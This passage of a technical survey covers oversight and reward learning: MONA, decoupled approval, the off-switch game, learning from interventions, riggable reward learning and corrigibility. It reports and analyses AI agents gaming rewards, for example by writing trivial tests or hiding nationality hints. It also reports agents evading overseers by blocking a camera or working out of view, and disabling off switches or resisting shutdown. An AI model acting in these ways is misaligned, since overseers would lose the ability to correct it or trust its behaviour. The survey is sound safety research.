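where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for rewards at later steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it therefore has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action and the rating for it, but no incentive to influence later states or rewards. An ordinary RL agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

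One test of MONA, Camera Dropbox, resembles an override. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An ordinary RL agent learns to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. With MONA, the agent pushes in one box and does not block the camera, because blocking it would increase reward only later and the overseer's approval gives no credit for doing so.

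Two other experiments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. An evaluator checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the problem. With ordinary RL, the model learns to write very easy tests and code that passes them without solving the problem. MONA uses the same ratings but gives the test-writing step no credit for the later code score. The model trained with MONA gets a lower observed reward than the one trained with ordinary RL, but its code does better on independent tests.

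In the second, the model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicts the correct answer perfectly, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learns to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrite. With MONA, it doesn't, and it reaches about the best score possible without that information.

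This test also shows why the overseer must not base approval on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result to rate the summary. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the rating no longer depends on what the trained model does later. The hidden hints returned anyway, because the frozen copy responded to the summary's tone and the trained model got a higher rating for it. Separating the evaluator from the agent doesn't help if the agent's output can still influence the evaluator's decision in this way.

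MONA and decoupled approval both rely on an overseer's foresight in place of the agent's own planning. MONA's overseer rates the action the agent takes, so a single action can still corrupt its own rating. A MONA robot would still bump the console, since the extra 5 arrives on the same step. Decoupled approval can remove that incentive, but only if its assumption about corruption holds, and Farquhar and colleagues consider that assumption stronger than their own. The coupled policy-gradient agent in REALab, which is close to MONA with approval as the only reward, tampered in 18% of episodes, compared with 6% after decoupling.

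MONA limits performance because the agent won't learn a strategy whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and experts at first thought was a blunder. Because of this limit, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still present MONA as an alternative to strengthening the overseer, but say that most of the Google DeepMind team's oversight work goes into debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge.

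It is also unclear how well MONA works when the approval comes from a learned model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, trained one program to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. In the original researchers' data, MONA with exact approval also eliminated hacking, but the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time, while ordinary RL hacked in 91.5% of cases. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the result to too little optimisation. Because the agent seldom completed the task, the run doesn't show whether it would avoid hacking once it became more capable.

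### A veto and a later stop

The same distinction applies to overrides. Suppose the robot can push a tall crate into the aisle, where it blocks the attendant's view. If the attendant can only stop the robot after it has begun to act, the crate may block the view before the attendant notices a problem. The log then shows no stop, and the robot learns that pushing the crate was acceptable. This feedback is coupled because the action affected the attendant's ability to judge it.

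With a veto, the robot proposes to push the crate, and the attendant decides whether to allow it while the aisle is still in view. Pushing the crate can't affect this decision, because the decision comes first. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which a person scores each proposed action before the agent takes it and may block actions that score too low. They call it impractical because the person has to respond before every action. Decoupled approval is meant to have a similar effect while letting the person respond later.

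Earlier actions can still corrupt a veto. If the attendant let the robot move the crate yesterday, the crate partly blocks the attendant's view today. An error that raised every proposal's rating equally wouldn't change which one the attendant preferred, but a crate is more likely to hide some dangers than others. It might make rough handling at the far end of the aisle look safe without changing the ratings for work at the near end, and decoupling wouldn't correct that. Short-sighted learning would at least not reward yesterday's decision to move the crate for making today's vetoes more lenient.

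A veto also has to rely on a forecast, which fits MONA's rule that approval shouldn't depend on observed outcomes. But the attendant may approve an action whose danger nobody foresaw. A later stop can limit the damage once the danger becomes visible.

The robot's proposal can also mislead the attendant. If the robot describes moving the crate as "clearing the aisle", the attendant may approve it without realising that the move will block the view. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The veto protects the attendant's judgement from the effects of moving the crate, but not from the robot's description of the move.

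## What can an override tell an agent about the true reward?

When the attendant vetoes pushing the crate into the aisle, the aisle stays clear for now. The robot could also take the veto as a sign that its designers don't want crates there, and keep the aisle clear when nobody is watching.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue for this second use in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They point out that people reveal what they want even when they aren't trying to teach. If someone switches a robot off in a panic, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward, and avoid the same disaster in future. The person had to step in anyway, so providing this information takes no extra effort. The information may also concern a problem the designers missed when they wrote the reward function.

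An agent can respond to an override in three ways. It can ignore the override, as Q-learning does when the log lists the executed action. This protects its value estimates, but if the reward function is wrong, the robot will try to push the crate again. It can count the override as a negative reward, which gives it a reason to avoid overrides. Or it can treat the override as evidence about the true reward and lower its reward estimate for the action that led to the override, without penalizing the override itself.

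### Updating on an override

Suppose the robot is unsure about shelving fragile goods in the narrow aisle. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that this is good work, worth 0.8 per step, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it is bad, worth 0. The attendant stops 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. If the attendant stops the robot, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | stop) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

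If the attendant lets it continue, the result is

P(bad | no stop) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03

Before the attendant does anything, the robot expects a reward of 0.64 per step from shelving, slightly more than the 0.6 for sorting. If the attendant stops it, its estimate for shelving falls to 0.25, so it goes back to sorting. If nobody stops it, the estimate rises to 0.78 and it keeps shelving.

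The second calculation assumes that the attendant is watching. If the attendant looks up only half the time, and the robot can't tell when, the chance of a stop falls to 45% for bad actions and 5% for good ones. A stop still raises the probability that the action was bad to 0.69, because bad actions are still nine times as likely to be stopped as good ones. If the attendant doesn't stop the robot, the probability falls only to 0.13.

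### An overseer with other reasons

These numbers are right only if the robot's model of the attendant is right. Suppose the attendant actually stops the robot whenever visitors walk through the warehouse, regardless of what the robot is doing. A stop is then equally likely for good and bad actions, so the probability should stay at 0.2. A robot that still uses the 90% and 10% figures raises it to 0.69 after the first stop. If it treats a second stop as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by nine again and reaches 0.95, although it has learned nothing about shelving.

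Treating stops as independent can cause errors even with a careful attendant. An attendant who mistakenly believes that a shelf is loose will stop the robot every time it uses that shelf. The first stop is fair evidence, since the attendant might have had a good reason. The second stop was certain to follow from the first, so it adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 0.69.

The robot could allow for this by being unsure about the attendant as well as the action. Suppose it thinks two kinds of attendant are equally likely: a careful one who follows the 90% and 10% pattern and a nervous one who stops everything.

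| Stops in a row | Probability that shelving is bad, if the robot is sure the attendant is careful | The same, if the attendant may be nervous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.25 |

After a long run of stops, the probability in the last column moves back towards 0.2. Even a careful attendant lets a bad action pass one time in ten, so the longer the run continues unbroken, the more likely it is that the attendant is a nervous one, whose stops carry no information.

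A 0.30 probability that shelving is bad still sends the robot back to sorting, because it then estimates that shelving is worth only 0.56. The robot would do better if it had already seen the attendant stop something it knew to be harmless, such as waiting at the charger. That would cut the probability that the attendant is careful from 1/2 to 1/11. A later stop in the aisle would then raise the probability that shelving is bad only to 0.21, and the robot would keep shelving.

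### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot that learns from being stopped would also let a human stop it. Their model has one robot, one human and one possible action. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know what the action is worth to the human. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

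Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +2 | If the action is worth −3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 2 | 0, because the human stops it | 1.2 |

Waiting is worth 1.2 more than either alternative because the human removes the bad case and keeps the good one. In general, if U is the utility of the action and π(U) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

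Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, in the sense of stopping exactly the actions with negative utility. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is 95% sure of +2 expects 1.75 from acting and 1.9 from waiting, so it still waits, but its incentive to wait has shrunk to 0.15 and would be zero if it were certain.

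An override is informative about the true reward only if the human's choice depends on what the action is worth. If stops hit half of all proposals at random, the robot that is 95% sure would expect only 0.875 from waiting and would do better to disable the switch. Its incentive to leave the switch on therefore depends on whether it treats a stop as evidence about the action's worth or as a random event.

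The argument also explains why standard reinforcement learning misses this incentive. In an ordinary MDP, an agent that is unsure about the reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one, as long as it can never learn more about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an off switch violates this condition because the human's decision to press it gives the agent information about the reward.

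This argument depends on several premises. The robot's only goal must be to maximize the human's utility, and its uncertainty about that utility must be well founded. The game lasts one round, and waiting carries no penalty. If waiting lowered the payoff by 0.2, for example because the human was slow to answer, the robot that is 95% sure would act at once. The argument also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

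### Humans who make mistakes

The premise of a rational human is the hardest to satisfy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. They model an erring human who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. Writing b for the amount of error, the human lets an action go ahead with probability

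π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/b))

With b = 1, the human wrongly stops an action worth +2 about 12% of the time and wrongly allows one worth −3 about 5% of the time. In the original example, waiting is then worth 1.0 instead of 1.2, and the robot still waits. But the robot that is 95% sure now expects 1.67 from waiting and 1.75 from acting, so it bypasses the human. The robot starts to do this at about 92% confidence.

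For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the two effects:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains when the human's decisions follow the utility, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human's decisions were random.

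*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models human error with a single number, the probability that the human acts rationally. If an irrational human always makes the wrong choice, the robot that is 95% sure waits only for a human who is right at least 93% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines several other models of limited rationality and finds that a robot with no uncertainty will disable the switch in all of them.

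In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. The loss in usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it then had trouble picking one worth proposing.

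### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

A rational human may still stop a good action because they lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

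| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user on version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The overall average is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though the user and the assistant share the same goal and the user makes no errors.

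The example also shows that what the assistant can learn from a refusal depends on when it asks. If it always asks, the user refuses because the code looks bad on average, but half of the refusals block legacy code that would have been worth 3. The assistant would therefore be wrong to conclude that every refused action had a low true reward. If it asks only about modern code, and the user knows this, a refusal shows that running the code would be worth −5.

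Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user already knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make deference less common. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best average payoff is 1, which the assistant achieves by always asking. If the user sees the full number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but to reach it the assistant must run one type of code without asking.

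Letting the assistant report everything it has observed solves the problem. In the original example, a user who knew the type of code would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. A limited channel may not help, and Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message makes it defer less.

### A general model of what a choice reveals

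The 90% and 10% figures for the attendant came from nowhere in particular. Jeon and colleagues offer a general way to derive such figures, which they call reward-rational choice. A designer specifies the options the person had, and then a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into something the robot might do. The person picks option c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

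where r gives the total reward of a course of behaviour, the sum runs over all the options, and β says how reliably the person picks the better one. With β = 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best option. The robot then uses these probabilities to update its beliefs about r by Bayes' rule.

A human with an off switch can let the robot carry out its planned behaviour or press the switch, which makes the robot stop at that moment and stay where it is. If staying still is worth 0 and b = 1/β, the formula for the human's choice is the same as for the erring human in the off-switch game. With β = 1, an attendant stops 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones if the bad ones are 2.2 worse than standing still and the good ones 2.2 better.

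A stop can be read as a comparison between the robot's plan and standing still, which is less informative than a rating. If the robot was about to cross a wet floor and then shelve some glasses, a stop at the doorway shows that the whole plan was probably worse than standing still, but not whether the floor or the glasses were the problem. A person who pushes the robot onto another path reveals more, because they chose that push out of all the possible ones. Jeon and colleagues add that the choice between kinds of feedback is also informative. Someone who presses the off switch when they could have gently pushed the robot presumably thought a push wouldn't be enough.

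The same formula covers demonstrations, spoken instructions and comparisons, so a robot can combine them with overrides by multiplying the probabilities. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the formula, including the version for the off switch, to work out which feedback would teach a robot most. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward is fixed, and that assumption is why the robot went from 0.69 to 0.95 when the visitors came through twice.

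The other risk is that the robot misjudges which options the person was choosing between. Suppose the attendant pressed stop because the robot seemed about to drop a box, but the robot had planned to put it down gently. The robot will compare stopping with putting the box down gently, when the attendant was comparing stopping with dropping it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

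The CR agent in Theorem 16 had no model of the person. Reward-rational choice provides one, but the robot's conclusions then depend on an assumption about how people choose.

### Overrides as penalties

Early experiments on learning from overrides avoided inferring a reward. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for four hours and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the job. When the catastrophes were simple, the system prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. Saunders and colleagues estimated that harder environments would need an infeasible amount of human labour.

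Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) went further in *RLIF* and used the interventions themselves as the reward. The agent gets a negative reward when a person steps in and zero otherwise, and it learns from this reward through ordinary reinforcement learning. The person only needs to see when something is going wrong, not be good at the task, so the agent can end up better at it than its supervisor.

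This works only if avoiding overrides amounts to doing the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) used RLIF to train an agent to land a simulated spacecraft under a supervisor that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The agent learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor never stopped it. Its total penalty was zero, the same as for a perfect landing.

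Pronovost and colleagues describe how much a supervisor's habits reveal in terms of the set of policies that avoid overrides as far as possible. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the set contains only the best policy, but if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, it contains a huge number of policies, most of which may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RLIF, once it avoids overrides, behaves as if every policy in the set had a reward of zero, so the reward it learns from doesn't favor landing over hovering.

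Their own method, RIFT, starts from a policy π₀ that already has some idea of the task, perhaps because it learned from demonstrations. At each step, the agent's objective is

−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where φ is the chance of a stop and KL measures how far the new policy π departs from π₀. The agent therefore avoids overrides while changing its behaviour as little as possible, and ω sets the balance. In the experiments, RLIF did well when stops were highly informative and got worse as they became less so, while RIFT improved on the starting policy across the range. The method takes its knowledge of the goal from π₀, so it would be less useful if that policy also tended to hover.

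Penalties are still used, often alongside a task reward. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots in delicate handling tasks, penalises the last few steps before a person takes over. The penalty is λ · ρⁱ for the action i steps before the final one, so with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5 the last three actions lose 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Earlier actions are penalised less because it is less certain that they contributed to the takeover. The method also limits the total penalty in episodes with many takeovers, because otherwise it could outweigh the reward for success. A separate question is whether an agent trained with penalties might try to prevent the takeover instead of the mistake.

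### Models of when people step in

A fixed penalty treats every override alike, while a model of the person can distinguish between them. Writing c for the effort of stepping in, the *MILE* model sets the probability of an override at

Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives ½ at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. Reward-rational choice predicts that people press an off switch half the time when it makes no difference, but in this model the effort of stepping in makes that unlikely.

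The effort of stepping in, c, also changes what the robot can infer. Suppose that a bad action is worth 2 less than the person's own action, a good action is worth the same, and the person predicts the robot correctly. As before, the probability that the action is bad starts at 0.2. With c = 1, a stop raises it to 0.57 and no stop lowers it to 0.05. With c = 3, people rarely step in, so a stop raises it to 0.97 but no stop lowers it only to 0.17. If the button is hard to reach, the robot should treat a stop as stronger evidence that the action is bad, and no stop as weaker evidence that it is good.

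Korkmaz and Bıyık tested *MILE* on a robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. The arm started with a policy that couldn't do the task. A person supervised three attempts at a time and could take over with a game controller, and the robot retrained after each round. After four rounds, or 12 attempts, it succeeded 80% of the time. Other methods that imitate people's corrections barely improved when given the same kind of data. *MILE* also did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks, but the simulated supervisor stepped in according to *MILE*'s own model, an advantage the method didn't have with a real person.

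In a separate study, ten participants took over on 30 to 40% of steps. The model predicted these overrides better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a baseline that always predicted no override.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a way to get more training data from each override. The software predicts a simulated car's path over the next second and draws it on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. The software records that the person preferred their own action to the car's in the current state and the next four states on the predicted path. Training then makes the preferred action more likely than the rejected one in all of those states, so the car learns about dangerous positions it never reached.

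After 10,000 steps of training supervised by real people, the policy completed 76% of test drives on its own. The best of eight earlier methods completed 46%, and a human driver completed 95%. The supervisors controlled the car for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% for that earlier method. In a separate test with a simulated expert, training only on the expert's corrections gave a success rate of 42%, and adding the preferences raised it to 81%.

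The extra preferences are guesses, since nobody asked the person what they would do further along the path. Steering left may be correct at one moment but wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues found that looking four steps ahead worked best, and that performance fell when they extended the preferences much further. They also assume that the person always knows the best correction, and they tested the method only in simulation.

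*MILE* and the method of Cai and colleagues both adjust the policy directly, without producing an explicit estimate of the true reward. Their experiments measure success at a task whose goal was clear from the start. The results show that overrides contain information about what people want from a robot, but the experiments don't test whether an agent could recover the true reward when its designers had specified the wrong one.

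Real supervisors may also not behave as these models assume. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, over 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers used a separately trained policy to compare each action with the best one available. The robot's actions just before an override were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People tended instead to step in when the robot's prospects had stopped improving for a while or had begun to decline.

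The 90% and 10% figures would lead a robot supervised by these people to blame the action it was taking when the person stepped in, when the person was actually objecting to the previous several seconds. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a model in which the chance of an override depends on how much the robot's prospects have improved over a recent window. To test it, they ranked six learning algorithms by how well each did with simulated supervisors, and compared the ranking with one from real people. Simulated supervisors that followed the model produced exactly the same ranking as real people, while those that reacted to single bad actions matched it less closely.

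The corrections were often poor too. People chose worse actions during overrides than in their own full demonstrations, and the robot's final policy preferred different actions in the same states, with equal or higher value. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this partly to tasks with more than one good solution. A person might guide the arm to grip an object from the left when the robot had been learning to grip it from the right. If the robot took that as evidence against its own grip, it would lower its value estimate for an action that works.

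## What happens when an agent can influence the overrides it learns from?

A robot that treats stops as evidence about the true reward has some control over that evidence, because its behaviour affects when the attendant steps in. If it works behind the tall crate, where the attendant can't see it, nobody will stop it, and it may conclude that its work there is good. This is the main argument for keeping overrides out of reward learning.

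### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask.

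A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R after a complete history h. The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, so that the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

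where the sum runs over the environments.

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected result. Write e(h) for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The sum

Σ P(h | π) · e(h)

must then be the same for every policy π, and this must hold from any point in the agent's history. If it doesn't, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian's average belief after seeing new evidence equals the belief it started with. The child's case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

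| What the child believes | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is ½ either way, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the goal |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the goal |

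In all three cases, the child's rule is to adopt whatever answer the parent gives. Whether the child can exploit that rule depends on what the child believes about the parents.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and its reward is 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward when the other side wins. Each reward function has probability ½ whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

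Armstrong and colleagues also give a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions and the same optimal behaviour. To do this, they enlarge the set of environments and, where necessary, invent reward functions. In the example of the parents who toss coins, the reward function when both say "banker" becomes 3/2 of the banker reward minus 1/2 of the doctor reward. The agent's behaviour is then consistent with learning a fact about the world, but nobody would have chosen that fact to define a good career.

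Riggable processes can also make an agent accept a certain loss of reward. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields at most 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher on either reward function taken alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, while for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions causes the best policy to make one.

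### What the Q-learning agents did

To test these ideas, Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small grid and trained agents on it with Q-learning. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked anyone gives each career a probability of ½.

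The experiment compared a standard agent, which adopts the first answer it gets, with a counterfactual agent. The counterfactual agent's goal is the one it would have learned under a fixed default policy, in this case going straight to the mother. Her answer counts as correct in the experiment.

| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent's behaviour | Its own estimate | Its correct return | Counterfactual agent's return |
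|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer changes its reward function. In the second row, the agent can predict the answer but avoids asking, because half of the banker's reward still counts until it hears the answer. A robot that could predict a stop command might likewise arrange never to receive it.

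Armstrong and colleagues show that the counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate this with an agent that must maximise whatever reward function people will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write the reward function itself. If its goal is instead to maximise the one people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

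A warehouse robot could use "work in plain view" as its default policy and learn from the stops that would have happened under that policy. Hiding behind the crate would then have no effect on its goal. However, the robot can't learn from stops that the default policy would never cause. If the default policy never involves handling glass, a real stop while handling glass doesn't change the reward estimate. The robot also needs a model of the attendant good enough to predict stops that never happened.

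### Penalties and evidence

With a fixed penalty for each override, the robot doesn't revise its goal, but it still affects which penalties it receives. Suppose it has found a rough way of shelving fragile goods that the reward function wrongly scores at 0.8 per step. The attendant stops it on 90% of the steps in view, and each stop subtracts 1 point. If the stopped steps still earn the 0.8, rough shelving averages −0.1 per step in view and 0.8 behind the crate. Sorting earns 0.6, so the robot moves behind the crate. Without the penalty, rough shelving would have earned 0.8 in either place, and the robot would have had no reason to hide. A larger penalty would widen the gap between the two places, because it would lower only the reward in view.

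Adding a penalty for hiding leads to a similar problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that penalties for deception or for blocking a shutdown button give an agent a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. They would rather remove the incentive than try to list every way of acting on it.

If the robot treats stops as evidence, the result depends on whether it interprets them correctly. Suppose it makes one trial placement in the aisle and then chooses a job for the rest of the shift. As before, it gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that shelving there is bad, and the attendant stops 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. In view, the chance of a stop is 0.26. The robot's average belief after the trial is

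0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03 ≈ 0.2

which is its belief before the trial. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. The robot can decide how much evidence to collect, but it can't expect the evidence to favour the answer it would prefer.

A robot that does correct Bayesian updating would choose to be watched. After a stop it would sort, for a reward of 0.6 per step, and otherwise it would shelve, for an expected 0.78, so a trial in view leads to an average of about 0.73. Behind the crate, the absence of a stop is not evidence about shelving, so the robot's estimate for shelving stays at 0.64.

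Now suppose the designers wrote a fixed rule for interpreting stops and forgot to include whether the attendant can see, but the robot's planner correctly predicts that nobody will stop it behind the crate. A trial there is then certain to raise the estimate for shelving to 0.78. This is more than the 0.73 from a trial in view, so the robot hides, even though its correct expected reward is still only 0.64.

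This incentive arises because the robot's planner predicts that it won't be stopped behind the crate, but its learning rule doesn't account for this. If the planner predicted stops there too, the robot would have no incentive to go there. But if it happened to work there anyway, its estimate would still rise, and a trial-and-error learner that used the new estimate to score its actions could learn to repeat them.

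### A sign error in the reward model

A robot can also ignore overrides without manipulating them, if its model of the reward makes them irrelevant. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a robot that is unsure about the reward and learns from a human's instructions, as in the off-switch game, but whose programmers may have made a mistake.

The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then appears to be worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human says about θ can change the robot's choice.

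In 5% of cases, the sign error is present and θ is 1, and the robot loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5. The robot can never earn more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does.

A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the same faulty calculation leads it to carry on. When Carey hard-codes the robot to obey, the human can recommend the safe action and press the button if the robot ignores the advice. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without an error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the button, a robot with the error does so, and the expected value is negative again.

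The off-switch game's guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence. Carey argues that meeting this condition in practice would require a robot that is uncertain about everything that could matter and has no bugs in its approximate reasoning. A shutdown button is meant for cases where the designers made a mistake, so he would rather rely on one small verified module than on a correct prior.

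Milli and colleagues proposed a check in which the robot follows the human's suggestions for a fixed number of steps, then tests how well its model predicts those suggestions. This can detect some errors, but Carey points out that the robot remains incorrigible with respect to any kind of error the check doesn't cover.

### When the agent no longer needs to ask

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring as it learns, even without a programming error. Suppose people try to shut an agent down, and it concludes that its current goal is wrong and that one of two others, equally likely, is right. People know which one. If acting on the average of the two goals is worth 5, and shutting down so that people can pursue the right one is worth 7, the agent would shut down.

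The agent may also be able to avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is better than people at reaching goals, this might be worth 9. The agent then resists shutdown now because it expects to learn the right goal later. Its reason to defer was that people knew more about the goal, but it can learn what they know by watching them.

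Making people's behaviour uninformative doesn't solve the problem, because the agent defers only if it believes that their actions depend on the right goal, and in that case it can learn from those actions. If no observation could show which goal is right, the agent would act on the average of the remaining goals, as an agent in an ordinary MDP does.

Some defenders of reward uncertainty reply that a rational agent should behave this way, because if it has correctly worked out what people want, and knows that it has, their corrections can only make things worse. Milli and colleagues prove a version of this claim. In Carey's summary, a robot with correct beliefs about the reward loses nothing on average when it departs from human instructions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues consider ignoring a shutdown command in such cases a feature, while Carey considers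 it a bug.

Arbital accepts part of this reply. If designers could write down a prior that would reliably lead the agent to people's real values, they could let it learn and would not need it to defer. The disagreement is about whether designers can write such a prior. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It illustrates the concern with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and might ask people about it, but nothing they say will make it reconsider making paperclips.

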